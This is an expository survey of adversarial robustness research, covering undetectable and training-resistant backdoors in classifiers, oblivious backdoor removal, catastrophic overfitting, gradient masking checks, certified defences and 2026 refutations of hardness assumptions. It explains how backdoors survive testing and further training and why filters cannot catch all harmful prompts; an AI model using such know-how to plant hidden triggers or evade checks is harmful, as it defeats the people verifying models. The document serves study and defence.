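Suppose some training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, and someone found a white-box undetectable backdoor for it. A backdoored model would pass every feasible test that the clean models pass, because any feasible test that separated them would detect the backdoor.

This also applies to certificates. A certification procedure must never approve a model that has adversarial examples within the stated distance, so it has to reject the backdoored models. An efficient procedure can't tell these from clean models, so it has to reject nearly all the clean ones too. Certified defences avoid the problem by training models whose robustness is easy to prove. For those models, a backdoor within the certified distance would be detectable.

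The bank could demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. That isn't enough against the white-box version, because the company tampers only with the random numbers. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers or verify that they were fair. Further training might not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network, at similar size and with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves it completely unchanged. (A bank that noticed this would, of course, have good reason to worry.)

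### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may still be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022 averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of the input. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids querying the model near the suspicious input. It adapts a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, one can pick a random number $u$, use the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then use it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. With 101 repeats and a fresh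 $u$ each time, the majority answer is wrong only about 1% of the time. An error planted at the pair $(x, y)$ has almost no effect, because the program is run on that pair only by chance.

A similar method applies to models whose correct output is close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input, reads the model's output at both, and extrapolates to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. Each point, taken alone, is distributed like ordinary data, so a model that is accurate on nearly all ordinary data is usually accurate there. The defender needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to the number of variables.

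The only assumption the guarantee makes about the model is that it is accurate, which the defender can check. But the task's correct outputs must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or something like a shallow decision tree, and the defender must know how the inputs are distributed. Extending the line also magnifies errors. In the basic theorem, the model's typical error must be $20n$ times smaller than the error allowed in the corrected answer, or about 61,000 times smaller for an image with 3,072 inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results, which don't cover photographs or text, as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

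### Adversarial training against an attack that stops working

Adversarial training needs a steady supply of adversarial examples. To save computation, many researchers generated them with a single gradient step. A model can lower its loss on these examples either by becoming robust or by changing so that a single gradient step no longer finds adversarial examples that fool it.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the second outcome in Inception v3, trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/256. The table compares its error rates with those of the same network given ordinary training.

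| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Small random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Strongest of 20 transfer attacks | 51.2% | 40.8% |

The network had become almost as accurate on images altered by the attack used in training as on normal ones. Adding a small random step before the gradient step more than doubled its error rate. The random step raised the error rate more than a second gradient step did, so at the original image the gradient was a worse guide than a random direction. Transfer attacks, which don't use the network's gradients, also caused more errors than the one-step attack. The loss curved so sharply around each image that the gradient pointed the wrong way. The gradient hadn't vanished, and on average it was larger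 than in the ordinary network (0.17 compared with 0.10).

Tramèr and colleagues tried to prevent this by also training on adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks, which the network being trained can't influence. The error rate under the strongest transfer attack fell from 40.8% to about 34%. The network remained vulnerable to white-box attacks with more steps or a random start.

### Catastrophic overfitting

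Wong, Rice and Kolter found in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that the failure can happen suddenly. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of projected gradient descent and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
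| The same, with training stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven smaller steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained against a weak attack overfits to that attack and loses its robustness to stronger ones, but its accuracy on normal images does not reveal the problem. In an example from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), this happened around the thirteenth pass through the training data. Accuracy under projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, dropped abruptly as accuracy under the one-step attack jumped. A defender who tested only with the one-step attack would have mistaken this for a major improvement in robustness.

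*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking, but researchers still don't fully understand it. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several fixes and says they don't adequately explain the mechanism. *SORA* (June 2026) still treats the collapse as a limitation that new methods have to overcome.

The table also shows that defenders can get most of the benefit of a much slower attack by adding a random start, which takes almost no extra computation. Wong and colleagues conclude that defenders don't need strong attacks during training, as long as the examples cover the whole allowed region and not only its corners. They confirmed this on small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which proved 96.8% of test digits robust at a budget of 0.1 after one-step training and 96.7% after training with projected gradient descent.

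The search used in training can be rough, but it has to keep finding examples that fool the model, and the defender needs a stronger attack to notice when it no longer does. For this check, Wong and colleagues' early stopping ran projected gradient descent on a few training images. If no one could find a model's adversarial examples, the defender could neither train on them nor know they existed, and would be exposed as soon as someone invented a better attack. The language models that were trained against a weak attack and stayed vulnerable to a stronger one were in roughly this position.

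### Tasks where learning to be robust is infeasible

Perhaps robust models exist but no efficient training method can find them. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* lists this as one of four possible reasons why classifiers are vulnerable. The others are that no robust classifier exists, that finding one takes too much data, and that researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm. The paper also gives evidence against the data explanation. With unlimited computing power, a learner can pick a robust classifier from a list of candidates using a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

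The clearest example of a task with this computational barrier comes from Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. It uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which turns an input $x$ into a single bit that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the key $k$. The two classes are

$$D_0:\ \big(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\ F_k(x))\big), \qquad D_1:\ \big(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\ 1-F_k(x))\big),$$

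where Encode is an error-correcting code.

The first bit reveals the class, so learning to classify ordinary inputs is trivial. If an attacker overwrites that bit with a 0, the classifier has to decode the rest and check whether the last bit equals $F_k(x)$. A classifier with $k$ built in can do this quickly, even if an attacker flips an eighth of all the bits. But a learner sees only examples, and predicting $F_k$ from examples would break the pseudorandom function. Under this attack, every efficiently learned classifier therefore does no better than chance. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which is the weakest assumption in cryptography.

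Here the attacker's search takes no effort, and all the difficulty falls on the defender. Degwekar and colleagues also construct a task in which robust classifiers exist but none runs efficiently. They do this by replacing $F_k$ with a function that is hard to compute even for someone who knows its definition.

Bubeck and colleagues stated that their hard-to-learn task has an efficient classifier that tolerates very large changes. Degwekar and colleagues observe that the efficient classifier known for this task can correct only a constant number of changed bits. Adding an error-correcting code fixes the construction.

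None of this makes it likely that classifying photographs is such a task. Degwekar and colleagues proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is infeasible, the task yields a one-way function and, under some further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised to get encryption out of image classification, so they suggest, optimistically, that where a robust classifier exists for a natural task, there is also an efficient way to learn one. Their proof uses a strict definition of infeasible, in which one efficient attack defeats every efficient learner. A task could be hard for today's methods, or moderately hard for all methods, without meeting that definition.

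### Why training for robustness can be harder than attacking

Marro and Lombardi show that making a ReLU network robust is harder in the worst case than attacking it. This is because an adversarial example is quick to check, while checking that parameters are robust means showing that no allowed change to the input changes the label, which is as hard as attacking the network.

The defender must therefore ask whether there is a setting of the parameters such that, for every perturbation, the label stays the same. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains the questions of this form, with one "there is" followed by one "for every". Even a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly could only check a proposed setting, and would still have to search for the right one. If P equalled NP, $\Sigma_2^P$ and NP would coincide.

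Marro and Lombardi offer this as an explanation for why attackers keep breaking new defences. The explanation is suggestive, but the proof concerns networks built to encode logic puzzles, and adversarial training does make ordinary networks partially robust. Marro and Lombardi also mention simpler advantages for the attacker, which probably matter more in practice. An attacker can study the finished model and concentrate on one input, while the defender has to protect many inputs at once without losing much accuracy.

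Counter-Attack, their method of attacking each input before certifying the answer, reverses this by moving the "for every" into the attacker's problem. The defender can't gain more than this. Any classifier that answers in polynomial time leaves the attacker with a problem in NP, so a model can't be both fast to run and $\Sigma_2^P$-hard to attack. The defender also has to do a lot of computation. Marro and Lombardi's experiments with exact attacks took about 45,000 core-hours, roughly one per image per network, on networks with at most about 80,000 parameters.

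### Detecting altered inputs

A defender who can't classify altered inputs correctly might settle for rejecting them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters that are separate from a language model can't in general catch all harmful prompts.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that letting a classifier reject inputs helps less than it seems to. If a detector correctly labels 90% of normal inputs, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version of those inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$, it can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust for at least 90% of inputs at a distance of $\varepsilon/2$.

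1. Run the detector on the input $\hat{x}$. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input that it accepts, and use the label of that input.

The search succeeds because the original input $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ of $x$, and the detector never accepts an input with a wrong label within that distance. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

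Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known figure without extra data was about 79%. Later attacks broke many of these detectors completely.

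The implied classifier is usually far too slow to run because its second step is a hard search. One could object that a slow robust classifier is unsurprising. Tramèr replies that researchers know of no way to gain robustness even with unlimited computation, and that a lack of data seems to be the tighter limit. This reply is in tension with the argument that data isn't the obstacle, but that argument counts examples only up to a constant factor and assumes a short enough list of candidates.

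The theorem also applies only to detectors that leave no undetected adversarial example within $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't rule out one that just makes such examples hard to find, such as Garg and colleagues' signature check. In Degwekar and colleagues' task, however, learning to detect is as infeasible as learning to classify. When the attacker overwrites a 1 with a 0, the result looks like a normal member of the other class to anyone who can't predict $F_k$, so a learned detector has to accept it or reject normal inputs as well.

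## What would justify believing that a search is hard

A defender who relies on difficulty needs good grounds for believing that the search is infeasible. A failed attack gives almost none, because it shows only that one attack, with one choice of settings, found nothing. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a new defence to a purported proof that P ≠ NP. Finding one error is enough to reject such a proof, and nobody has to produce a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. They think readers should assume that a defence isn't robust until its designers give a convincing argument that it is.

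### The grounds cryptographers have

Cryptographers can't prove that most of their schemes are unbreakable either, because such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. They rely partly on reductions, which turn any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to some other problem. Garg and colleagues give a reduction for their signature classifier, showing that anyone who fools it within the budget can forge a signature. Every failed attempt to forge signatures is therefore evidence that the classifier is hard to fool, even when the people trying weren't working on adversarial examples.

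A reduction gives us reason to believe that a search is hard only if we have reason to believe that the underlying problem is hard. In 2012 Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev published what they called "very strong hardness guarantees" for ring-LWE, a problem used in lattice cryptography. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) objects that their proof assumes the hardness of problems on ideal lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. It argues that attacks have since weakened the security of ideal lattices so much that no expert would now recommend them as a foundation. If that is right, the proof is still valid but gives much less reason to believe that ring-LWE is hard than it seemed to.

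Cryptographers also want a parameter, such as key length, that they can increase to widen the gap between the user's work and the attacker's. A better attack then needn't be fatal to the scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. According to CyberScoop, the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength, so keys would have to double in size to give the same security. HAWK's designers could have doubled the key size, but that would have removed much of the scheme's appeal. They withdrew it instead (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*).

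In 2003 the cryptographer Moni Naor proposed judging assumptions by whether anyone could prove them false. An assumption is falsifiable if someone who can break it can prove so by solving randomly generated challenges whose solutions are quick to check. The claim that nobody can find the two primes whose product is a given number is falsifiable, because one multiplication checks an answer. Garg and colleagues' security game has the same form, because an attacker who wins it has proved the break.

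### What empirical defences have had

Most defences for image classifiers come with falsifiable claims, so researchers have been able to refute many of them. An error in an attack, like the one in the first critique of "Ensemble everything everywhere", is also easier to catch when the claim is precise. Claims about language models are harder to test because someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

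None of the broken defences came with a reduction, though some had theorems about other things. The theorem for k-Winners-Take-All helps explain why following the gradient fails, but it doesn't show that an attacker who succeeds some other way must have solved a hard problem.

The defences also lacked a parameter that works like key length, since extra noise, cleaning steps or pixels raise the attacker's work only modestly.

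Zimmermann and colleagues name adversarial training and its variants as the only empirical defence to have held up over time, and Zhang and colleagues still treated it as the exception in 2024. But adversarial training doesn't depend on adversarial examples being hard to find. Ordinary gradient attacks find them for a large share of test images, and on small networks exact solvers find few that standard attacks miss. Its record is therefore better evidence that many of the images where attacks fail have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget than that such examples exist and are hard to find.

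### Five warning signs

Without a reduction, an evaluator can at least check whether the attack was competent. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a model's gradients are masked and give a reason for each.

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps. The longer attack should be strictly stronger, so it has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker could ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack, so knowing more should never hurt.
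- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the whole image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none. Random changes are usually far less effective than directed ones, so the gradient attack should have succeeded first.
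- A much larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Every change that the smaller budget allows is still available under the larger one.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) measured several of these signs on CIFAR-10. One network, trained against a one-step attack with a budget of 16/255, classified 71% of normal images correctly. Its accuracy rose to 77% under a one-step attack at 8/255 and to 88.5% at 16/255, but fell to 0% under projected gradient descent. Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, kept 4% accuracy when the attacker had no limit. At 8/255, its accuracy was 73.5% under projected gradient descent but 39% under AutoAttack.

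Gomes considers these checks crude. Most give a yes-or-no answer and don't show how much of a model's apparent robustness comes from masking. They can also leave an evaluator unsure, because the right attack may not have been found yet.

Each sign comes from comparing two results, one of which should in theory be better for the attacker. If that result is worse, an attack is weak, but finding the expected order doesn't show that either attack is strong. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs might miss some cases of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that many researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test, and cites eight examples.

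Popovic and colleagues found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, which had shown none of the five signs. This defence adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns how much to add. On 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 4/255, the network without noise had 50.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent, and a version with noise in its weights had 60.6%. When the attacker averaged gradients over 25 random draws at each step, the noisy version's accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust.

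All sixteen versions that Popovic and colleagues tested, across two types of network and two budgets, did better than the network without noise under the plain attack but worse under the averaged one. The noise probably made each gradient less accurate without making it useless. More steps and larger budgets would then still help the attacker, and the results would come out in the expected order. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding the averaged attack to the checklist, but say that even this may not catch every case.

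### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack directly by giving it a problem that is certain to have a solution. This resembles the tests with known answers that exposed weak text attacks on GPT-2.

1. Take a test image, and keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Draw many random points well inside the allowed region around the image, and one or more points at its edge.
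3. Train a new last layer to answer 0 for the image and the inner points, and 1 for the points at the edge. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the image. An input labelled 1 exists within the budget, so a good attack should find one.
5. Try roughly as many random points as the attack made queries. If random search succeeds about as often, the attack has shown no skill.

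They rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original ones, because very large scores can stall an attack, as happened with defensive distillation. If a defence includes a detector, they run the test twice, once requiring the attack to find an example that the detector accepts and once requiring one that it rejects. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one of these runs.

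Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences. To pass, an evaluation's attack had to find a planted example for at least 95% of images. Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

For one of the two defences, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After this was fixed and the number of steps was raised from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%. The other defence was a detector whose designers had attacked only the classifier. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

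Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One had attacked the label that the classifier predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't catch this, because its new classifier is always right about the starting image. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore describe passing as necessary for a good evaluation, but don't claim that it is sufficient. Four attacks also broke a defence even though they failed the test.

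Zhang and colleagues later ran the test on the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere", which passed only 60% of the time. This was a strong sign that the reported robustness was too high, and the test didn't require a better attack.

The test is less useful for supporting the claim that adversarial examples exist but are infeasible to find. If a defence made every search infeasible, the planted examples would be infeasible to find too, so even the best possible attack would fail the test. An attack could also pass the test on a network with a hidden 128-bit trigger by finding the planted examples, but still miss the trigger. The test can expose a bad attack, but neither passing nor failing shows that a good attack would fail to find adversarial examples.

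### Proving that no adversarial example exists

A certified defence doesn't depend on how hard the search is. Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, can provide a certificate for any classifier. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise in each colour value, and let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that, if $p$ is above one half, no change smaller than

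$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in $\ell_2$ distance can alter the answer. As before, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The argument goes as follows.

1. Changing the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$.
2. The change loses the most votes if the boundary of the winning label is flat and at right angles to $\delta$. No other shape is worse for the defender.
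3. Even then, the winning label keeps a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$ of the votes, which is more than half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $R$.

If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and 99% of noisy copies get the same label, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58$. The proof holds for any network and any amount of computing power the attacker has.

The defender can only estimate $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Zhang and colleagues give 1,000 noisy predictions per input as a typical number, which means each classification takes about a thousand times as much computation. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 predictions agree, a defender who wants 99.9% confidence can conclude only that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of $2.46\sigma$. With 100,000 predictions, the limit is $3.81\sigma$. The defender can also increase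 $\sigma$ to enlarge the radius, but too much noise obscures the image.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. Carlini and others raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 0.5 amounts to a typical change of a third of a brightness level per colour value. The $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 in RobustBench's ImageNet tests allows an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 6.1, about twelve times that radius.

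Changing one colour value from its minimum to its maximum moves an image a distance of 1, which is outside a certified radius of 0.5. Garg and colleagues point out that changes larger than the certified distance can still fool a classifier while the image looks the same to a person. The certificate also doesn't cover a tilted camera or a backdoor that needs a larger change. It guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can have a certificate too.

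### Hardness assumptions that fell in 2026

Cryptography has no such certificates for most of what it protects, and it relies on conjectures that can be wrong. Several conjectures about hard problems, in cryptography and elsewhere, were disproved or weakened in 2026.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of $n$ points. The textbook methods take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps. For decades nobody improved on those exponents. Researchers hypothesized that nobody could, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that the AI model Claude had discovered, which lowered the exponents to 1.9992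 and 2.9995.

This makes almost no difference in practice. Ignoring constants, 3SUM on a billion numbers now takes about 1.6% fewer steps, and the list would need $2^{1250}$ numbers for the steps to be halved.

The evidence for the hypotheses had looked good. Both problems reduce to a third one, about triangles in sparse networks, which many researchers considered among the most reliably hard problems in the field. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried similar approaches without success. But a reduction that shows B to be at least as hard as A also turns a fast algorithm for B into a fast algorithm for A, so one discovery refuted a whole group of hypotheses. Many problems connected by reductions are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the outcome a success for their field, saying that the hypotheses "were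 made to be tested."

Later that month OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time to solve 3-SAT puzzles must grow exponentially. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

A defender can therefore rely on a false conjecture and still be safe if the margin is large enough. A change in the fourth decimal place of an exponent would barely weaken a cipher with a margin of $2^{100}$. A defence that multiplies the attacker's work by a few hundred has no comparable margin.

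The results on lattices came closer to systems that people use. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (30 November 2026), a new panel of cryptographers reviewed a quantum algorithm from Anthropic that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This is $n^{O(\log n)}$ if the number of structured components is fixed and $n$ is the size of each. If an attack's cost is $2^{cn}$, doubling $n$ doubles the exponent. If the cost grows like $n^{\log_2 n} = 2^{(\log_2 n)^2}$, going from 256 to 512 raises the exponent of 2 by only 27%, from 64 to 81. Increasing $n$ therefore adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

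The two US standards that rely on structured lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep $n$ at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components. CIRG estimated that the new attack on their smallest versions would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks would take vastly fewer, but they are still far from feasible. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for those systems.

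CIRG recommended continuing the move to these standards, and NIST (2026) said it remained confident in them. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and it advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and design systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before.

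Years of failed attacks by people are weaker evidence that a search is hard when AI systems can find attacks those people missed, whether the target is a cipher or a classifier. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies said AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, though these did not pose an immediate and widespread threat.

The lattice review was possible because the claims were specific. Within two weeks of seeing the results, the reviewers could say which problems the attack affected, which parameter had lost its expected value and roughly how many operations a break would take. No defence that relies on obfuscated gradients has come with a claim that anyone could review this way. CIRG also asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Such records would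 make failed attacks on a classifier more informative, especially if they came from people who had hoped to succeed.
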